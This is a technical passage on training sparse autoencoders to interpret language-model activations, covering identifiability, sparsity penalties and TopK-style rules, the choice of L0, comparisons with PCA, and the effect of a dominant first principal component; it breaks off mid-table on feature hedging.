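Delisle and Tan prove a more general result. If the dictionary vectors have length 1 and the coefficients aren't negative, then the coefficients that reconstruct an activation exactly must add up to at least the activation's length. They reach this minimum only if every vector in use points in the same direction as the activation. Building a direction out of two vectors tilted by an angle θ to either side of it costs 1/cos θ times as much. This is 1.41 at 45° but only 1.02 at 10°, so the penalty strongly discourages large tilts and barely notices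 small ones. (A limit on the number of coefficients has no such effect if it is loose. Both pairs of vectors above stay within a limit of two.)

### When the activations determine the dictionary

A dictionary is *identifiable* if the activations determine it uniquely, except for the order and scale of its vectors. As Zhao notes, the order is always arbitrary, and so is the scale, since one can double a vector and halve its coefficients without changing the result. Neither affects interpretation.

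The more serious conditions come from the theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which assumes that there are enough different combinations of features and that the vectors aren't too similar.

The first condition fails when two features always occur together. Suppose every picture of a car in the dataset also shows a road. If the two strengths are always in the same proportion, the activations contain only one direction, the sum of "car" and "road", and no method that relies on reconstruction alone can divide it correctly. If the strengths vary independently, the activations contain some information for separating the features, but a sparsity penalty may still combine them. When the two features have perpendicular vectors, the L1 penalty is lower for those vectors than for the pair rotated by 45° only on pictures where the weaker feature is less than 41% as strong as the stronger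 one. If most pictures have a prominent car and a prominent road, the penalty is therefore lower with a "car plus road" vector. Adding pictures of empty roads is a better remedy than changing the penalty.

The second condition fails when two features have nearly parallel vectors. If the vectors are 10° apart, a single vector halfway between them reconstructs either feature with a squared error of less than 1% of its squared strength. A second vector would therefore improve the fit very little, and using it to represent something else may reduce the total error more.

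Even if a unique best dictionary exists, training may not find it. Fitting Z and D together is a non-convex problem, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that no small change improves but that isn't the best overall. Rocchi and colleagues report that small changes in the sparsity, the number of vectors or the random starting point can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. When Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds, only 47% of one dictionary's vectors had a close match in another. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the vectors are the right ones.

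### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is instead a small network trained to compute the codes directly. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Older autoencoders often used a hidden layer much narrower than the input to compress it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that an SAE's hidden layer can be wider than its input because a whole dataset covers many concepts but a single text contains only a few. The layer can have room for all the concepts while using only a few units at a time. Each hidden unit is called a *latent*.

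For one activation, an SAE goes through these steps:

1. It subtracts an offset, such as the average activation.
2. The *encoder* takes the dot product of the result with one reading vector per latent and adds a bias to each. This gives one number per latent, its *pre-activation*.
3. A non-linear function turns the pre-activations into the code. ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, while TopK keeps only the K largest.
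4. The *decoder* multiplies each latent's dictionary vector by its coefficient, adds up the results and restores the offset.
5. During training, the *loss* is the squared error of this reconstruction, plus λ times the sum of the coefficients if there is an L1 penalty. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the biases to reduce the loss, and then moves on to the next batch of activations.

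Suppose the dictionary is "car", "cat" and "grass", and the encoder uses the same three vectors. If we ignore the offset and biases, the pre-activations for the car picture (3, 4, 1) are 5, 0 and 1. ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the decoder returns 5 × "car" + 1 × "grass" = (3, 4, 1).

For each language model in their experiments, Delisle and Tan collected five million activations from a middle layer. They trained SAEs with four times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, so the SAE for GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, had 3,072 latents. TopK kept 64 latents for each token. Training ran for 20,000 steps with 4,096 activations each, so it used each activation about 16 times on average.

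An L1 penalty doesn't enforce sparsity if the dictionary vectors can grow without limit. Doubling every vector and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty, and repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without setting any more coefficients to zero. The usual remedy is to rescale each dictionary vector to length 1 after every training step, which also makes the coefficients of different latents comparable.

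A latent has a reading vector in the encoder and a writing vector in the decoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) makes the two identical, which halves the memory needed and removes any doubt about which vector represents the feature. This didn't harm performance on the residual stream, but performance dropped somewhat on activations from inside the model's feed-forward layers. Delisle and Tan start with identical vectors and then let them change separately, which suits features that overlap.

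**Dead latents.** Some latents stop firing altogether. With ReLU, a latent whose pre-activation is negative for every input always has a coefficient of zero. A small change to its reading vector doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't update that vector. The same happens to a TopK latent that never ranks among the K largest.

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 latents, 286 of which were dead at the end of training. They fixed this by adding a loss called AuxK, which penalises the error when latents that haven't fired recently are used to reconstruct what the main reconstruction missed. Only those with the largest positive pre-activations are used. The loss gives the unused latents a gradient and pushes them towards whatever the rest of the dictionary reconstructs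 badly. All the dead latents recovered, and the quality of the main reconstruction barely changed.

A latent that rarely fires isn't necessarily dead, since it may represent a rare feature. In one of Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, only 5,098 of 14,336 latents fired on more than about one token in a thousand. Some of the rest may be dead, but this count alone isn't enough to tell which. Still, the number of latents in regular use can be much smaller than the number in the dictionary.

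### Why the encoder only approximates the best code

If the dictionary vectors are perpendicular, an encoder can compute the best code exactly. Under an L1 penalty, the best non-negative coefficient for each vector is its dot product with the activation minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. A ReLU encoder computes this if its weights are the dictionary vectors and its biases are all −λ/2.

When the vectors overlap, the right coefficient for one of them depends on which others are present. Add "tree", with the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8), to the dictionary of "car", "cat" and "grass", and allow two coefficients per picture. The car picture (3, 4, 1) contains a car and some grass but no tree. Its dot products are 5 for "car", 0 for "cat", 1 for "grass" and 3.2 for "tree". An encoder that uses these dot products as coefficients and keeps the two largest would choose "car" and "tree". The decoder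 would then return (3, 5.9, 2.6), a poor reconstruction of (3, 4, 1).

A method that works in stages avoids the mistake. It first picks "car" and subtracts 5 × "car", which leaves (0, 0, 1). The dot products with the remainder are 1 for "grass" and 0.8 for "tree", so it picks "grass" next and reconstructs the picture exactly. The reading for "tree" was high only because "tree" overlaps with "car", and the subtraction removes that overlap's contribution. Sparse coding algorithms make such corrections repeatedly, but an SAE's encoder makes a single pass.

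Training can reduce such errors by giving the encoder better reading vectors. For example, it could learn to read "tree" with a vector perpendicular to "car". But "car", "cat" and "grass" span all three dimensions, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, and it can't read "tree". Any usable reading vector for "tree" therefore responds to at least one of the other three, and the encoder will get some combinations wrong. Some errors are unavoidable whenever a dictionary has more vectors than the layer has dimensions and the inputs combine them freely.

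A latent can therefore fail to fire when its feature is present, even if its dictionary vector is correct. One can also keep a trained dictionary but replace its encoder with a slower sparse-coding algorithm, which is worth considering for a small number of important inputs. For the millions of activations needed in training, the encoder's single pass takes much less compute.

### What SAEs gain over PCA

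A linear autoencoder with no penalty offers little beyond PCA. Peng and colleagues mention the classic result that PCA gives the lowest reconstruction error when the encoder and decoder are linear. If such an autoencoder has fewer latents than the layer has dimensions, it learns the subspace spanned by the top principal components. It won't necessarily learn the components themselves, because the decoder can undo any reversible mixing of the latents. With as many latents as dimensions, it can copy its input. Any advantage in an SAE's individual vectors must therefore come from the sparsity and the non-linear function.

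Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with PCA on identical activations, leaving out the outsized PC1 and giving each method 64 coefficients per token. "Fixed" PCA used the next 64 components after PC1 for every token. "Adaptive" PCA kept the 64 largest coefficients for each token, from any of the components after PC1. The results are the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so lower is better.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
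|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 |

Adaptive PCA is a more informative baseline than fixed PCA because, like the SAE, it can use different vectors for different tokens. This accounts for 45% of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE in GPT-2, 31% in Gemma-2-2B and 23% in Pythia-6.9B. The rest of the gap comes from the SAE's vectors.

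The comparison isn't quite fair, because the SAE selects its 64 vectors from a set four times as large as the layer's number of dimensions. But the extra vectors probably don't explain most of the remaining gap. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, Delisle and Tan halved the SAE's width, and its FVU rose only from 0.149 to 0.176, still less than half adaptive PCA's. A larger concern is that they evaluated all the methods in the table on activations from the training data, although the SAEs' results on new text were similar.

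Better reconstruction doesn't make the vectors meaningful. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues tested more directly whether they were, in one of the first applications of SAEs to language models. They gave GPT-4 examples of text on which a latent fired and asked it to describe what the latent responded to. A language model then used the description to predict the latent's coefficients on other text. The latent's interpretability score was the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients. They scored individual neurons, random directions, principal components and independent component analysis (ICA) components the same way, using 150 vectors per method in each layer.

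The SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about the same as ICA by layer 4, and barely higher than the other methods in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the decline may partly be due to a flaw in the test, because latents in late layers are often easier to understand from their effect on the model's output, which GPT-4 couldn't see. The absolute scores were also modest. Among the first five latents in one layer, a latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, but one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description.

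The ICA result is consistent with what Liu and Han found three years later, when they made ICA converge more reliably. Both studies suggest that part of an SAE's advantage over PCA comes from looking for rarely active, non-Gaussian directions, and this search doesn't require a dictionary wider than the layer.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the vectors isolate what the model uses. They took sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a model should complete with "Bob". They then replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa", ran the model again, and copied coefficients from this run into the original one, one latent at a time, until the output resembled the "Vanessa" version. SAE latents required fewer copied coefficients and smaller changes to the activation than principal components did. A dictionary trained with λ = 0 did not have this advantage, which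 is good evidence that sparsity was responsible. However, the sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so even copying every coefficient left the output further from the intended one.

In the neutrino study by Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues, PCA merged two properties. Their model processes data from IceCube, a detector that records flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. Some pulses carry an "auxiliary" flag, meaning that no neighbouring sensor picked up a signal at about the same time, so they are more likely to be noise. The tenth principal component combined clean events with events dominated by auxiliary pulses, while the SAE had separate latents for them. One latent distinguished bright, clean events from auxiliary ones with an AUROC of 0.91. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen event of the right kind scores higher than one of the wrong kind, so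 guessing gives 0.5.) Another picked out auxiliary events with an AUROC of 0.84. When the researchers compared only events with similar brightness and pulse counts, both remained well above chance, at 0.79 and 0.85.

It is less clear that the model itself represents these as two features. Clean events in this dataset tend to be bright, and auxiliary ones dim, so the two kinds lie at opposite ends of one scale. A principal component can cover both ends with positive and negative scores, but an SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs at least two latents even if the model treats the scale as one quantity. When the researchers trained four SAEs with different random seeds, the bright-clean latent passed their tests in three, but the auxiliary latent passed in only one. They describe the underlying structure as a continuous axis spread over many latents, with 194 becoming steadily less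 active as the share of auxiliary pulses rises and 135 becoming more active.

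## Choosing the penalty and how many coefficients may be active

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) must choose how many latents should be active for a typical input and which rule should enforce that limit. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that an SAE with the wrong L0, the average number of active latents, learns the wrong vectors. They therefore consider it a mistake to plot reconstruction error against L0 and accept any point on the curve that looks sparse enough, as researchers have often done. The rule matters too, partly because real activations often contain one direction with far more variance than all the others combined.

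### Five rules

The oldest rule is the *L1 penalty*, which adds λ times the sum of the coefficients to the loss. It sets no limit on the number of active latents, so a complicated input can use more of them than a simple one. But λ controls L0 only indirectly, so researchers have to find a suitable value by trial and error. Delisle and Tan tuned their penalties towards an L0 of 64, but L0 ranged from 49 to 74 across seven language models. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target.

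*TopK* keeps the K largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues chose it in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) because it sets L0 directly, and they used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. They concede that forcing every token to use exactly K latents is probably not ideal.

*BatchTopK* relaxes this by keeping the b × K largest coefficients across a batch of b inputs, wherever they occur. K is then the average number of active coefficients per input and can be a fraction. Pooling the inputs this way makes the code for one input depend on the rest of its batch, so a fixed threshold replaces the pooling after training.

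*JumpReLU* gives each latent its own threshold. A pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. Training adjusts the thresholds under a sparsity penalty. This requires an approximate gradient, because a small change in a threshold either leaves a coefficient unchanged or changes it abruptly.

Gated SAEs use one calculation to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first.

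The dictionary of "car", "cat" and "grass" shows how the rules differ. The car picture has pre-activations (5, 0, 1), in that order. Suppose a busier picture has (3, 4, 2).

| Rule | Code for the car picture | Code for the busy picture |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | (4.5, 0, 0.5) | (2.5, 3.5, 1.5) |
| TopK, K = 2 | (5, 0, 1) | (3, 4, 0) |
| BatchTopK, K = 2 on average | (5, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 2) |
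| JumpReLU, thresholds 2, 2 and 0.5 | (5, 0, 1) | (3, 4, 2) |

TopK drops the grass from the busy picture, which adds 2² = 4 to the squared error. BatchTopK drops the fainter grass from the car picture, which adds only 1. JumpReLU keeps the grass in both pictures because "grass" has a low threshold, but it would drop a "car" reading of 1. A gated SAE could return the same codes as JumpReLU.

Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 latents and the same L0, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU with an L1 penalty, and about as accurately as a gated SAE. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso focus on BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which they describe as the current state of the art.

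### Shrinkage

The table also shows the main drawback of the L1 penalty, which is that it makes every coefficient too small. Take a single feature with strength 1 and a dictionary vector that points exactly along it. The SAE chooses the coefficient z that minimises

(1 − z)² + λz

The derivative is −2(1 − z) + λ, which is zero when z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2 the coefficient is 0.9, even though 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. The penalty lowers every active coefficient by the same λ/2, so weak features shrink by a larger fraction. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 shrinks by 10%, a feature of strength 1 shrinks by half, and any feature weaker than 0.5 is set to zero.

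Gao and colleagues measured this by freezing a trained dictionary and the choice of active latents for each input, then finding the coefficients that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the best coefficients were larger on average than those the encoder produced. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and went in both directions equally. But correcting the coefficients closed only part of the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of SAE. The rest must come from the dictionary vectors or the choice of active latents.

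### The concepts a latent can isolate

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each rule also limits the shape of the concepts it can find. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent fires when its reading of the activation exceeds a fixed value, so the region of activation space where it fires has a flat boundary. The latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

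For example, suppose the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) stand for no pain, mild pain and severe pain. A latent can fire for severe pain alone, or for both mild and severe pain. It can't fire for mild pain alone, because any flat boundary with mild pain on one side has either no pain or severe pain on the same side.

A TopK latent fires when its pre-activation is among the K largest. If we ignore the biases, tripling an activation triples all the pre-activations and leaves their ranking unchanged. TopK can therefore separate concepts that lie in different directions, but not mild pain from severe pain. It also uses the same K for every input, which assumes that all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

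Hindupur and colleagues tested these claims on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. They scored latents by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) and *recall* (the share of the concept's occurrences that it catches). In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents picked out a cluster far from the origin perfectly, with an F1 of 1. For a cluster nearer the origin, which no straight line could separate from the rest, F1 never exceeded 0.5. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both clusters.

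Another experiment used a 128-dimensional space containing five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions. The other rules used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, different parts of speech also needed different values of K.

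Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation to a set of reference points instead of taking dot products. Its best latents had the highest F1 scores on the clusters, the artificial grammar and ten classes of photograph. But all these tests treat concepts as mutually exclusive groups of points, which favours a method based on distance, and they don't claim that SpaDE is best in general. Under the linear representation hypothesis, mild and severe pain are one feature at two strengths, and a single latent represents both well, with a coefficient of 1 for mild pain and 3 for severe. The evidence against a fixed K is stronger because it doesn't depend on treating concepts as clusters.

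### Too few active coefficients

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied the effect of L0 by generating artificial activations from features they had chosen. Their smallest model had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One of the features tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with BatchTopK at an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from that solution. The latents for the four features each acquired a positive amount of the shared feature's vector, but none of one another's. When they made the correlations negative, the latents acquired a negative amount of the shared feature's vector.

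To see why, take a simplified case in which a road appears in 60% of pictures with a car and 30% of pictures without one. Suppose that both features always have strength 1 and that the limit on active coefficients never leaves one for the road. The reconstruction can then only match the average amount of road in each group. The error is lowest when the offset adds 0.3 units of "road" to every picture and the "car" vector adds another 0.3. If we swap the percentages, the offset adds 0.6 and the "car" vector adds −0.3. The "car" vector contains no "road" only if roads are equally common with and without cars.

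Negative correlations are common in language because most topics make most other topics less likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

Their larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. They trained SAEs with three values of L0:

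| L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, with the most common features worst affected |
| 11 | All features recovered |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are still correct |

The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, restricted to the same number of coefficients, had an error of 4.88. The SAE learned the wrong dictionary because that dictionary reconstructs the activations better, not because training failed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below the true value, some small change to the correct dictionary always reduces the expected error, so more training or a better starting point can't solve the problem.

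This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer whichever has the lower error at a given L0. At an L0 of 5, this test would reject the true dictionary. An SAE with an L0 of 1 also reconstructed activations better than the true dictionary limited to the same L0, although its vectors bore little resemblance to the features. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a vector for every possible activation, but we would learn nothing from it.

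The same problem appears in more realistic artificial data. The standard dataset in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies (such as "dog" within "animal") and a true L0 of 34. One type of SAE chose its vectors in stages, like the procedure that subtracts "car" before looking for "grass". It reconstructed activations better than the others but was no better at recovering the true features. Nested SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the activations by themselves, matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly.

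Gradually lowering L0 to its intended value during training seems safer than raising it. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried both on the 50-feature model, where the true L0 is 11. When they lowered L0 from 20 to 11, the SAE recovered the features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

### Estimating L0 from the dictionary

In a real model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many vectors contain a little of the same common feature, they overlap. The average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary vectors measures this overlap. For the 50-feature model, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

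Their main measure, the *nth decoder projection*, compares the dictionary with the activations. They take the dot product of each activation with every dictionary vector, sort the results from largest to smallest and record the value at position n. They choose an n well above any plausible L0, so that a vector at that position shouldn't represent anything in the input. Its dot product with the activation should be close to zero if each vector represents one feature, but when vectors contain pieces of many features, the dot products spread out and the score rises. In language models, the score worked best with n at about half the number of latents.

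They trained BatchTopK SAEs with many values of L0 on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama, the score had a clear minimum. For Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range that included its minimum. In both models, the score jumped when L0 became too low, and the bend just before the jump (the "elbow") was at an L0 of about 200.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran over 100 tests of whether a classifier could recognise a labelled concept from only a few latents. Performance peaked around the same elbow in both models. This is decent evidence for the method, because the score is computed without the labels. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models, so they conclude that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

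They acknowledge that the score rises consistently when L0 is too low, but not always when it is too high. On layer 12 of Gemma, the score for JumpReLU SAEs had a clear minimum only when n was about half the number of latents. Using the score also requires training a series of SAEs. They recommend it as a way to avoid L0 values that are clearly too low, which seems about right. Performance in the classification tests peaked at an L0 of about 200 for the concepts and SAEs tested, but this doesn't mean that the model has 200 active features per token.

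### When one direction dominates

In many language models, an SAE uses many of its coefficients to represent a single direction, rather than the ordinary features we have assumed so far. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance. The cause is a small number of enormous values that early layers write into a few dimensions on a few tokens. These values are often almost independent of the text, and they cause later layers to attend to the tokens that carry them.

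Such a large PC1 makes the usual measure of reconstruction misleading. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits into two parts:

FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.9989 and the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so the first part is close to zero. Outside PC1 the SAE leaves 33% of the variance unexplained, but this adds only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, to the unexplained share of the total variance. The SAE therefore still explains 99.96% of the total.

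PC1 also makes different training runs produce different latents. Let v be the PC1 direction, and let u be any direction perpendicular to it. Two vectors of length 1 that lie 60° to either side of v are

0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u

Their sum is v, because the u parts cancel. So the SAE can reconstruct one unit of PC1 with a single aligned vector and a coefficient of 1, or with these two vectors and a coefficient of 1 each. An L1 penalty favours the aligned vector, because the penalty is 1 instead of 2, but TopK allows either. There are infinitely many choices of u, and each training run can produce a different one.

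These vectors look very important if we judge a latent by how much worse the model's predictions get when we set it to zero. Removing one of the pair leaves a squared error of 1, as much as removing both, and three quarters of that error is along u, where the two vectors had cancelled. If each vector is 80° from v, removing one causes over eight times as much error as removing both.

This matches what Delisle and Tan observed. They counted two latents from different runs as the same if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with 27 of 50 random latents. The problem came from a small group of latents, about 1% of those in regular use, that were partly aligned with PC1. For the top 50 latents in four of the models, removing only the part of each latent's contribution outside PC1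 damaged predictions 88–100% as much as removing the whole contribution.

When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK in GPT-2, agreement between runs on the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. In Pythia-1.4B, a penalty weight of 0.1 raised agreement from 10% to 94%, but a weight of 10 cut L0 from 64 to about 8 and left over half the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

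The penalty didn't make GPT-2's SAE represent PC1 with one vector, although the simple example suggests it would. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 increased from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. But different runs now mostly found the same ones. High agreement between runs therefore doesn't mean that each top latent represents a separate concept.

The same pattern holds across the five rules. This table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that matched between runs.

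| Model | PC1's share | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |

Only the L1 penalty gives high agreement in every model. The gated SAEs also have a penalty, but it applies to whether a latent is switched on, not to the size of its coefficient. When Delisle and Tan also penalised the coefficients in the gated SAEs for GPT-2, agreement rose from 11% to 98%. So L1's penalty on large coefficients, which causes shrinkage, also discourages SAEs from using large vectors that cancel each other out.

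**Removing PC1.** The alternative is to subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what is left and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the models where PC1 had caused trouble, agreement on the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 also fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%, partly because the ordinary SAEs in three of the models had used about 63 of their 64 coefficients on latents partly aligned with PC1 whenever a token had one of the enormous values.

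Someone who already has a trained SAE can keep it unchanged and exclude the latents partly aligned with PC1 when ranking latents by importance. This removed only 0.7–3.9% of the latents in regular use, and the new top 50 matched between runs 77.5–96% of the time. To test steering, Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 latents and tried to use them to change a model's preference between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking but worked 32% of the time with the corrected one. The gains in GPT-2 (9%) and Qwen (4%) were much smaller.

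Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary reproducible. Agreement across all the latents in regular use stayed between 44% and 68%. Some layers don't need a remedy. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and the top 50 latents already matched 96% of the time.

### Is there a single correct L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial models have a correct L0 by construction. There are several reasons to doubt that a real model has one.

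The best threshold can differ between latents. For layer 12 of Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted the dot products between activations and dictionary vectors at four values of L0. At 10 and 2,000, the dot products were widely spread around zero, which suggests mixing. At 200, the spread was much narrower. At 750, most were even closer to zero, but a large new group of high values appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. This may be why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK in the classification tests at high L0.

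The best L0 also depends on the dictionary, so it can differ from the average number of features active in the model. In *SynthSAEBench*, an average of 34 features are active, but the recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. If each latent represented one feature perfectly, fewer than 34 latents would be active on average, because the other features would have no latents.

The best number of active latents may also depend on what the latents are for. Gao and colleagues tested SAEs for GPT-2 small as they raised K. The best single latent at first predicted a labelled concept better, then worse. Simple explanations of latents, based on patterns of words, generally got worse, but this trend did not hold when K came close to the layer's 768 dimensions. With K = 512 and only 2,048 latents, many latents fired so often that they were easy to explain. Removing a latent affected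 fewer output words, which they regard as desirable, until K reached 512, when the trend reversed. No value of K was best on all three measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report in *SynthSAEBench* a trade-off between precision and recall that depends on L0. A detector that must not miss anything may therefore need a different L0 from one that must not give false alarms.

*Invariant Atoms* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice may matter less than *Sparse but Wrong* suggests. It retrained a related sparse method with different limits on the number of active vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score for how selectively the coefficients respond to meaning stayed between 1.68 and 1.91 at every limit, even though reconstruction was very poor at a limit of 4. For a DeepSeek model, the score was below 1 at the lowest limits and rose above 1 at moderately higher ones. The limit therefore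 seems to need to reach a minimum that differs between models, rather than match a single best value. However, a vector that mixes two related features could still respond selectively to meaning, so these results don't rule out the kind of mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found.

The evidence for a lower bound on L0 is stronger than the evidence for an exact value. Values below the elbow damage every latent, at least in artificial data. A range of values above the elbow is probably reasonable, and the best one depends on the layer, the dictionary width and the purpose.

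### Setting the sparsity in practice

1. **Inspect PC1.** Compute its share of the variance with and without the first token of each text. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, the problems were severe in most models where the share was 93% or more, and absent in the two Gemma models, where it was 78% or less. If the share is high, leave out the few activations with extreme lengths, rescale each activation or train with PC1 removed. Leaving out extreme activations can be enough. For a set of published SAEs for Qwen models, the error outside PC1 was about 99 times the total error, and dropping about 0.8% of activations reduced the ratio to 1.03.

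2. **Choose a rule that makes L0 easy to set.** BatchTopK is convenient for comparing values of L0, and JumpReLU is worth trying if the best L0 turns out to be high. A small L1 penalty can be added to either kind of limit on the number of coefficients. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK after the first 10 of 50 passes through the data, so that the SAE first learns to reconstruct. It then picks the weight that makes latents respond most consistently to one kind of input, among the weights that don't worsen reconstruction.

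3. **Train a series of SAEs.** Keep the width and data fixed and use widely spaced values of L0, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Within each run, start with a higher L0 and lower it to the target.

4. **Look for the elbow.** Plot the nth decoder projection and the average similarity between dictionary vectors against L0. Discard the values at which either measure jumps. If the curve is flat above the elbow, start just above it, and compare a few higher values on labelled examples of the concepts you care about.

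5. **Use reconstruction only as a check.** Measure the error outside PC1, and reject an SAE if the error is too large for the intended use. Among the SAEs that pass, a lower error is not a reason to prefer one. Repeat the search after changing the layer, the data or the width.

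## Choosing how many vectors to seek in a layer

The best L0 depends on the dictionary's width, so training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also requires choosing the number of latents. If the dictionary is too small, single latents mix separate features. A larger dictionary has room for more features, but it may also learn more specific variants of features that a smaller one would find, and the latents for the broad versions can then fail to activate on some relevant inputs or disappear.

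### Too few latents

If an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, some features get no latent. This would do little harm if every latent represented one feature and ignored the rest. But Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when features are correlated, latents take on part of the features that have no latent of their own, because this lowers the reconstruction error. They call this *feature hedging*. (Too low an L0 causes similar mixing, even in a dictionary with room for every feature.)

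For example, take two perpendicular vectors of length 1, "car" and "taxi". Every taxi is also a car, so a picture of a taxi has the activation "car" + "taxi". Suppose that 30% of pictures show an ordinary car, 10% show a taxi and the rest show neither. An SAE with one latent that points exactly along "car" reconstructs ordinary cars perfectly but misses the "taxi" part of every taxi, so its average squared error is 0.10. If we tilt the latent's vector by an angle θ towards "taxi", and use it for both reading and writing, the average error becomes

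0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term, the error on ordinary cars, rises slowly at first, while the second, the error on taxis, falls quickly. Their total is lowest at about 17°, where it is 0.07. The mixed vector therefore has 30% less error than the correct one, and this error is what the SAE is trained to minimise. The mixed vector is also the first component of uncentred PCA, which finds the single vector with the lowest error. A sparsity penalty makes little difference, because the tilted latent fires on the same pictures as before.

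Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single latent on artificial activations made from two perpendicular features. The result depended on how the features occurred together.

| How often the second feature occurs | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
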